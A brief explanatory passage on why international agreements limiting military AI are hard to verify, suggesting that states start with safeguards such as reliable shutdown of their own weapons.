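An agreement between states to limit military AI would be hard to verify. Satellite images can show missile silos, but not whether a drone needs human permission to fire, and an army could change the drone's software overnight. Inspectors would need access to code that both sides consider secret, or a technical way to check it without revealing the rest. States could begin with safeguards that each has a reason to keep even if the other cheats, such as a reliable way for commanders to shut down their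 own weapons.
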